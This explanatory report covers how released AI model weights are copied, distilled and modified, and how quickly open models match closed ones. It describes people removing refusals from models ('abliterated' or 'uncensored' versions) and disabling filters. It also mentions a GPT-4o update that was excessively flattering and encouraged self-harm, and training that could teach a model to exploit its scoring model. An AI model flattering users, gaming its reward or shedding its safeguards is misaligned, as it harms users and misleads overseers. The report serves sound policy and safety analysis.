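# How quickly released AI models are copied, and whether their safety training survives

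## What can be copied from a released model, and where its safeguards sit

AI developers release their models in two main ways. Some, such as Anthropic, run the model on their own computers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface. Others, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the model itself for anyone to download. Anyone can duplicate or alter a downloaded model, and competitors can collect the answers of a model that stays on its developer's servers and use them as training material. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon, and many add further protections around the model. How quickly copies appear and whether they keep these safeguards matter a good deal in deciding whether to publish a powerful model, because nobody can take a published model back.

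### Weights

A downloaded model is mostly a very large file of numbers. Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass signals to one another. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The finished weights, which developers also call parameters, determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights, standard software and enough hardware can run the model and change it without asking anyone.

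The files are big but manageable. The larger of OpenAI's two downloadable models of August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 GiB. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it fits on a single 80GB graphics chip, and its smaller sibling runs on systems with as little as 16GB of memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is at the other end, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. (Running it is another matter.)

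Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas people can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The press often calls open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or code. Customers can still change the behaviour of some closed models without having the weights. OpenAI, for instance, lets them fine-tune GPT-5 through its service.

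### How developers make a model

Training happens in stages, and different safeguards enter at different stages.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text, and sometimes images or audio, through the network over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for the largest models. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, according to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and is hard to remove afterwards.

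Next the developer fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. To improve the model's skills, the developer can show it good answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training algorithm rewards the better ones. The developer also uses safety fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

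That is the tidy version. For a real one, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model from a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. They began with an experiment in which they rewarded the base model only for correct answers in the required format. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, went from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself they used a longer sequence:

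1. They collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning to start from.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other material, such as writing.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct reasoning.

To score harmlessness, Guo and colleagues trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. The fourth stage lasted 1,700 training steps and used rewards of this sort only in the last 400. They kept that part short because they found that training longer on these rewards could teach the model to exploit the scoring model instead of improving. So DeepSeek's safety fine-tuning was a late and fairly small addition to a model that already had its abilities, though it was mixed with skill training rather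 than run as a separate stage.

### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Training can build two kinds of safeguard into a model's weights. Developers can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and they can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did both for gpt-oss. It filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data and taught the model to refuse during later training.

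A model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper on filtering pretraining data, quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. On that account, fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little further fine-tuning can bring a hidden capability back. If refusals work like this, a person who removes them can use the ability underneath, but would have to find the information elsewhere if the model lacked it.

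Service-level safeguards sit outside the weights. They include filters on what users type and what the model answers, monitoring for misuse, identity checks, account bans, and the developer's power to withdraw or replace the model. Choosing the customers is another. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, recount. Zhipu AI, which published the weights of its GLM-5.3, has no comparable say over who uses that model. (Fasano and colleagues write for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu.)

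DeepSeek published safety scores for R1 with and without the software that screens conversations on its own service, a comparison that is rarely available. The software checks each user's query against a list of sensitive keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety standards to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, for review, and the service retracts the answer if the review finds a violation. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, R1 scored 89.3% for safety with this system and 35.0% without it.

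Guo and colleagues attribute R1's weakness on HarmBench to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so that weakness is poor evidence about weapons. They also report that R1's average over six safety benchmarks drops from 95.0% to 85.9% without the filter, but the whole drop comes from HarmBench, the only one of the six for which they list a separate bare-model score. Still, the comparison shows that a service's safety score can differ a lot from the score for its weights. For other companies' models, the same table has only the combined figure.

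Once a model's weights are public, every downloaded copy includes only the safeguards built into the weights. Developers can publish a filter alongside the model, but anyone running the model can leave it out, and Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" to disable. Nobody can monitor all the users centrally or ban one of them. The developer also cannot withdraw a faulty version from people who have already downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that open models carry different risks, partly because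 it cannot add protections or revoke access later.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can choose to restore service-level safeguards by adding its own filters and bans. DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service build a review system like its own, and OpenAI tells developers that in some contexts they will need extra protections to match those of its own products. Safeguards can also be added to the software that lets a model act on a computer. People who download a model and run it themselves decide which of these safeguards to use. In an interview for *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argued that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an AI agent has permission to do.

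### Four kinds of copy

"Copy" covers several things that have little in common technically.

An **identical copy** is the same weights held by someone other than the developer. Usually that person downloaded them, though a closed model's weights could in principle be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

A **modified version** is a model that someone makes by changing released weights. They might compress the weights to save memory, merge them with another model's, or fine-tune them.

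A **distilled student** is a model trained on the outputs of another model, its teacher. Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so it works on closed models too. The student is usually smaller than the teacher, but it doesn't have to be. Bengio and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3 one of R1's "smaller" students, but both models have 671 billion parameters, according to DeepSeek's paper.

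An **equivalent model** is one that another developer trains separately and that matches the earlier model on some stated measure.

| Kind of copy | What the copier needs | What carries over | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | The weights, and hardware to run them | Everything in the weights: abilities, refusals, gaps in knowledge | All service-level safeguards |
| Modified version | The weights and suitable software; for fine-tuning, also examples and some computing | Usually most abilities; refusals and gaps only as far as the change spares them | All service-level safeguards; possibly some refusals or abilities |
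| Distilled student | A supply of the teacher's answers, and a model to train on them | Whatever the answers display, including any refusals among them | The teacher's service-level safeguards, and anything its answers never showed |
| Equivalent model | Data, chips, skilled staff and money for a separate training run | Nothing directly; only the score matches | All the original's safeguards, unless the new developer builds its own |

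One model can have several of these labels at once, because each label describes its relation to another model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models built on other developers' open weights. Two of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematical reasoning, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). R1-Distill-Llama-70B is both a student of R1 and a modified version of Meta's Llama. Any safeguards it has could therefore come from Meta's training or from R1's answers, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning could have weakened the ones from Meta. Information missing from R1 would not be missing from this model if Llama already contained it.

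### Hard cases

A compressed model file can be an identical copy or a modified version, depending on whether it keeps the released values. Developers often shrink a model by quantization, which means storing each weight with less precision. OpenAI did the later training of gpt-oss with most of the weights already at 4.25 bits each and published the model in that form. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 218 GiB instead of 60.8. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's description of its model, also lists a quantized format. A person who downloads either model as published has an identical copy. So does a person who unpacks gpt-oss into the 16-bit format, because the values stay the same even though the file more than triples in size. File size is therefore a poor guide to whether a copy has been modified. A person who rounds the weights further has made a modified version,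 because the original numbers are gone. An identical copy has the original's refusals by definition, but someone has to test whether a rounded one still does.

The second case is a student that learned partly from a closed model's answers and partly from other data. Nearly every student fits this description, since its base model learned from ordinary text first. A model that may have learned from a closed model only by accident is harder to classify. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books and says that it did not deliberately add machine-written text. But some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and Guo and colleagues concede that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. If that made V3-Base a distilled student of OpenAI's models, almost any recent model trained on web data would be one too, and the term would stop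 being useful. It is better to reserve "distilled" for cases where a developer deliberately trains on a particular teacher's outputs, and to say which abilities the developer trained that way. The label then depends on intent, which outsiders often cannot check.

Lastly, a model can match another on one benchmark without matching it on others. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a competition mathematics test, against 79.2% for OpenAI's closed model o1. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. These results support calling R1 equivalent to o1 on AIME, but not in general.

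Averaging over many benchmarks helps in comparing models, up to a point. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of them into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A high index score also does not guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index. A claim that one model has caught up with another should therefore include the measure used, and so should any figure for how long catching up took.

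### Three questions

For each kind of copy there are three things to find out.

The first is how soon the copy appears. For an identical copy, this depends mostly on download speed. For an equivalent model, people usually measure the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching the same score.

The table shows what happens to the safeguards in identical copies. In modified versions and student models, the outcome depends on what the copier did, and only experiments can show how much of the safeguards survives.

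No one can recall the weights after a model is released. Someone may still be able to retrain a copy that has lost its safe behaviour to behave safely again, which researchers call realignment, but this helps only with copies whose holders want it.

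## How fast released weights spread and modified versions appear

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. On 10 March, two weeks after Meta's announcement, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on a MacBook. Gerganov wrote in his notes that it took him an evening. The programmer Simon Willison soon had a small version of LLaMA running on a laptop.

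When developers publish their weights, no leak is needed, and the first identical copy exists as soon as the first download finishes. On a one-gigabit connection, that takes about nine minutes for gpt-oss-120b and three and a half hours for Kimi K3. Running the copy is harder. Kimi K3 needs about twenty 80GB chips just to hold its weights, while gpt-oss-120b needs one.

Many people download modified versions of a model rather than the original. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Before the end of the month, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, counted more than 500 models derived from it. Together they had 2.5 million downloads, about five times as many as the original weights. The original gpt-oss-120b has millions of downloads a month, which may be partly because it is small enough to use as published.

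Download counts are a poor guide to the reach of the big 2026 releases, because a hosting company with one copy of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can serve thousands of customers. Zhipu's page for *GLM-5.3* shows about 1,060 "likes", which measure little besides interest. Outsiders also can't easily reconstruct how a model spread in its first days. Hugging Face publishes only running totals of downloads, as *Racing to Release* (2026) points out, so the early figures are lost unless someone recorded them at the time.

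### The first versions without refusals

Most modified versions are ordinary adaptations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with further pretraining and 4% to quantized models. But some people modify a model to remove its refusals. They call the result "uncensored", or "abliterated" if they edited the weights directly instead of training the model further.

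The gaps below are upper limits, since somebody may have published an altered version earlier and attracted less notice.

| Model | Weights published | Altered version published | Gap | What the altered version lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 18 April 2024 | 20 April 2024 | 2 days | Refusals in general; the maker started from Meta's base model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 18 February 2025 | 29 days | Refusals on topics that the Chinese government censors |
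| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 13 August 2025 | 8 days | Much of the behaviour OpenAI added after pretraining, including refusals |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 28 August 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 1 day | Refusals in general |

This evidence is anecdotal. All four models were famous, and most of the dates come from the people who altered them. Those people also had different goals. Perplexity, an AI search company, altered R1 because it objected to political censorship, while Jack Morris, a researcher, altered gpt-oss-20b to try to recover something like a base model. The 29 days for R1 probably reflect Perplexity's schedule more than the difficulty of the work.

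*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs' census of altered models on Hugging Face, provides better evidence that altering a model is quick. One account in the census altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

The GLM-5.3 version of 29 August has 753 billion parameters, and its maker advertises it for authorised security testing and research. It had 487 downloads when its page was last indexed.

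Paid services soon offered altered versions of GLM-5.3 that customers could use without owning the hardware. Reports that one such service was available within about two weeks of the weights' release are correct, but paid access was advertised even earlier. It appears in a copy of another maker's page indexed on 2 September, five days after the release, though whether anyone had bought it by then is unknown. By November, the gateway RouterPlex, which sells access to AI models, listed prices for five abliterated models, according to *RouterPlex prices five abliterated routes* (2026).

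### How many there are

More than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Other counts are higher, mainly because they don't rely on tags:

- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models by tracing which models and datasets each one came from.
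- Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), profiled 8,608.
- 10a Labs searched for keywords and known makers, had GPT-5 sort the results, and ended up with 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

A repository is a page of files, and many hold the same model in different forms. Of the 12,360 repositories, only 3,471 are original altered models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies of them, 547 are merges, and 178 are datasets. So, in the cases 10a Labs could find, people removed a model's safeguards and published the result closer to 3,500 times than 12,000. No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and the search left out other hosting sites such as China's ModelScope.

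Altered models make up less than 1% of the 1.86 million models that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted on Hugging Face. The typical altered model is small, and 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop.

Makers published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. 10a Labs attributes the increase to a free tool, released that November, which automated work that had previously required some programming knowledge. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. The tool was used to make 54% of new originals in early 2026, which fits that explanation, although some of its users would presumably have made altered models without it.

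### Uploads and use

*Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) argues that publishing a model is now so easy that a release is no longer strong evidence that anyone uses it. Download counts are better evidence, but they can also mislead.

Lin and colleagues report that the 11,598 models in their study were downloaded an average of 15,461 times each, and that the most popular was downloaded nearly 20 million times. That model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model that the French company Mistral AI released without safeguards. It is on the list because Lin and colleagues define "uncensored" as lacking safeguards, which includes models that never had any. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases from Mistral AI or the research group EleutherAI, and they account for about 40% of all downloads in the study. Only 8% of the models on the list passed 10,000 downloads, so the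 median altered model must have far fewer than 15,461.

Some altered models are downloaded widely. On Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, one prolific maker's altered "DeepSeek-R1" has about 673,000 downloads, and the same maker's altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 175,000. The altered "DeepSeek-R1" comes in sizes from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which match the distilled models trained to imitate R1 and not R1 itself. The download count is therefore evidence about these smaller models, and much weaker evidence about altered frontier models in private hands.

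10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. It classed a quarter of them (411) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. Most of the projects are obscure. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", or an average of seven each. Lin and colleagues also confirmed 52 websites that run on uncensored models. Many of these sites are for erotic role-play. One site reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month.

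Outsiders mostly can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. The evidence is anecdotal, according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026). It cites users on X who said they had made pornography with abliterated models, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. These claims are hard to check. The evidence is clearer for images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

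An altered model may be less capable than the original. The maker of the 29 August GLM-5.3 version claims a score of 84.11% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within about 1.5 percentage points of the original. This result, from the maker's own testing, suggests that the model has kept its knowledge, but a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of long, difficult tasks such as breaking into a computer system. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. These results don't establish that a stripped copy writes exploits as well as the original does.

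### Why people make them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a widely used removal tool, calls safety training "censorship". Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't mean that anyone will use the model for harm. A model that refuses to write attack code is of little use for authorised security testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. Makers of the altered GLM-5.3 models say the models are for this kind of testing.

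Defenders also run into refusals and other restrictions. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models through commercial services, but this did not work, according to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). The guide advises security teams to have an open model ready on their own machines. The incident is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for abliterated models, since an open model might do the job with its refusals intact.

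Critics worry more about distribution than about the editing itself. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from giving everyone the finished product. George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against such threats, told a conference that near-frontier capability was now available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn".

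The data on use seem to support Woodward's point. GitHub projects built on altered models became more common from mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs links that growth to the spread of ready-to-run versions on Ollama. If so, casual use depends more on convenience than on the supply of altered models.

### What takedown can do

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that merely answers everything isn't obviously designed for any of those, so whether it breaks the policy depends largely on how its maker describes it. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had marketed it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November the same maker still had an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 on the site, along with another abliterated GLM-5.3 that was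 open to anyone who accepted its conditions. Other makers' models that mentioned offensive hacking in their names or descriptions also stayed up. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

Part of the explanation may be that the company waits for complaints. Lin and colleagues found that it acted on user reports but did not proactively restrict uncensored models. Only 16.5% of the uncensored models on their list carried the company's "not for all audiences" label, and labelled models remain available. Licences have not stopped people either, since at least a quarter of the open models behind the websites in the study were used in breach of their licence terms.

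When a host removes a model, copies usually remain elsewhere. In March 2023, Meta had GitHub take down a tool for downloading LLaMA, but the weights kept circulating. Other users repackage each original altered model 2.4 times on average, by 10a Labs' count, and Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. Compressing an altered model doesn't restore its refusals, so a repackaged copy is as compliant as the model it came from. After the image-model site Civitai banned models made to generate likenesses of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

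Takedowns might have more effect on the people who repackage models than on those who alter them. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs census, and one of them alone produced 36%. Hugging Face has since removed the second largest, which had published 936. 10a Labs says copies of those models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Removing such accounts would also hurt other users, because some of the accounts convert models of every kind. The third largest had published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were altered.

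Pressure on hosting companies could also limit the use of altered versions of the largest models. Few people can run a 753-billion-parameter model at home, so most users of an altered GLM-5.3 will need a company to run it for them, and that company needs chips and a way to take payment. Civitai, for example, introduced its ban because payment processors demanded it.

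## How long it takes for an open model to match a closed one

Someone can remove the refusals from a new open-weight model within days. Matching a closed model takes longer, because another developer has to train its own model to the same level and then publish the weights. Most recent estimates of the delay are between three and seven months, though tests with unpublished questions give eight to ten months.

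### The formula

The open-closed lag of an open-weight model is its release date minus the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. In symbols:

lag(o) = r(o) − min { r(c) : s(c) ≥ s(o) }

Here o is the open model, c is any closed model, r is a model's release date and s is its score on the chosen test.

For example, Moonshot published the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 on a general index kept by Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a closed model released on 13 November 2025, scores slightly lower, at 149.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also closed, came out five days after GPT-5.1 and scores 153.5. The lag from Gemini 3 Pro to Kimi K2.6 is 153 days, or about five months.

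This measure looks backward from an open model to when closed models were at the same level. People deciding how to prepare usually want the forward-looking gap, which is how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, and nobody can know that until an open model catches up. For instance, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the same index. The forward-looking gap for that score is at least the time since the model's release, and could be much longer.

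Once an open model has caught up, the backward and forward gaps are the same number of days, but the backward gap is assigned to the date of the match and the forward gap to the closed model's release date. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of its benchmark scores on 20 January 2025. Those 130 days (4.3 months) are the backward gap for January 2025 and the forward gap for September 2024. Analysts mostly use the backward gap because an average of forward gaps for recent closed models is biased toward short gaps, since it can only include models that an open model has already matched.

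### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it was worried about misuse. On 22 August, 189 days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replication of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the weights of its full version in November.

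GPT-3 took much longer to match. OpenAI described the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020. Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B, a model of the same size, to researchers on request in May 2022. Two months later an international group called BigScience published BLOOM, which was almost the same size, for anyone to download. Several companies had trained comparable models sooner but kept them private. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022, identified the cost of computing and the shortage of people with the right engineering experience as the main obstacles.

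The lag was about six months for GPT-2, two years for GPT-3 and four months for o1-preview. I wouldn't infer a trend from three famous cases, and the open models matched GPT-2 and GPT-3 more in size and design than in score. R1's four-month lag also depends on the test, because R1 matched OpenAI's full o1 model on AIME less than seven weeks after o1's release but was still well behind it on SimpleQA.

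### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to avoid relying on any single test. The difficulty is that no two models have taken quite the same set of tests, and an average over whatever scores happen to exist would reward models that had only taken easy ones. Epoch's solution resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers:

1. Epoch collects the scores of many models on dozens of benchmarks. The table has a lot of gaps.
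2. It assumes that each model has one number for capability, C, and each benchmark has one for difficulty, D. Each benchmark also has a slope, a, for how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).
3. It finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks together.
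4. It sets the scale. Only differences between C and D affect the expected scores, so Epoch can choose two reference points. It puts the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
5. It estimates the uncertainty by drawing a new set of scores at random from the old set, with repeats allowed, and fitting everything again. It does this many times.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 (a made-up figure). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one that is eight points more capable should score 69%. If both models were 40 points more capable, they should score about 98% and 99%, so an easy benchmark can make two models look equal when they aren't.

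Because each model gets only one capability score, the formula treats uneven strengths as noise. Scores also change when Epoch adds data and refits the formula. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the October 2025 table and 147.3 in the May 2026 table.

### Epoch's general estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the estimate for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found a lag of four months, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points).

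They calculated the gap daily over the period, rather than applying the formula above to each new open model. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it. The gap was the number of days since that date, and they averaged the daily gaps.

This differs from the simple formula in two ways. First, the lag is calculated daily, so it grows until a better open model comes out, which makes the average longer. An open model that is three months behind at release is five months behind two months later if no better one has come out. Second, Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the random resamples, which makes the average shorter. When they required the open model's own score to be higher, the estimate rose from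 four months to six.

I think six months is the better figure for most purposes, because "not significantly worse" is an easy standard to meet when the scores are this uncertain. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6, for example, has an interval from 148 to 159. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The gap in months can also shrink while the gap in points stays the same. If closed models start improving twice as fast, an open model that stays 8 points behind will be half as many months behind. The highest score on the index rose by about 9 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and then by about 15 points in the next seven months.

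The newest general estimate is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and on 3 December it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so the lag given for "open models" applies only to the best one or two.

### Cyber tasks

Governments have paid most attention to hacking, partly because the gap is the time defenders have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first public estimate of the gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and uses two kinds of test.

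One test is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in web applications. Eighteen are suitable for a technical person without security training, and eight need an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

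The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. To take it over, a model has to complete a chain of 32 steps without help, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending up level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The simulated network has no defenders, so a real network would be harder to take over.

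AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from those results. It fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the network test, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed, though the 2026 comparison includes only two models, which are too few to be sure. AISI also considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results, since it has fewer networks to test on and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track during a long task.

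AISI cautioned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. At least one open model now has. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the ability available to everyone has gone up.

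Other groups have found similar gaps. Lyptus Research, whose work The Decoder reported, tested models on 291 hacking tasks and rated them by how long a person would need to do the tasks they could complete. It found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. These figures suggest that, at any given time, the best open model can complete hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

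Epoch's separate index for hacking, the Cyber-ECI, combines about fifteen benchmarks in much the same way as its general index. Most of them measure how well a model can build exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on the index and matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

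### Other abilities, and smaller computers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai), on mathematics, science, software engineering and hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released 187 days earlier, and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, released 131 days earlier. Zhipu may have put more effort into hacking and related coding skills, or the difference between the two lags may be noise.

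Epoch AI also tested whether models could reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind (*Open-weight models*).

None of these estimates is for biology, the other field where governments worry most about misuse. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right, so the results can't be used to estimate a lag. A cyber estimate can't replace a biology one, and AISI says its results don't carry over to other abilities.

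All these lags are measured up to the publication of the weights, and most people can't run the largest models at home until well after that. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that finding, now over a year old, still holds, companies that can afford a rack of chips get an ability after about half a year, and hobbyists get it within a year.

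| Source | Published | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking: 70 short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
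| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking: 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
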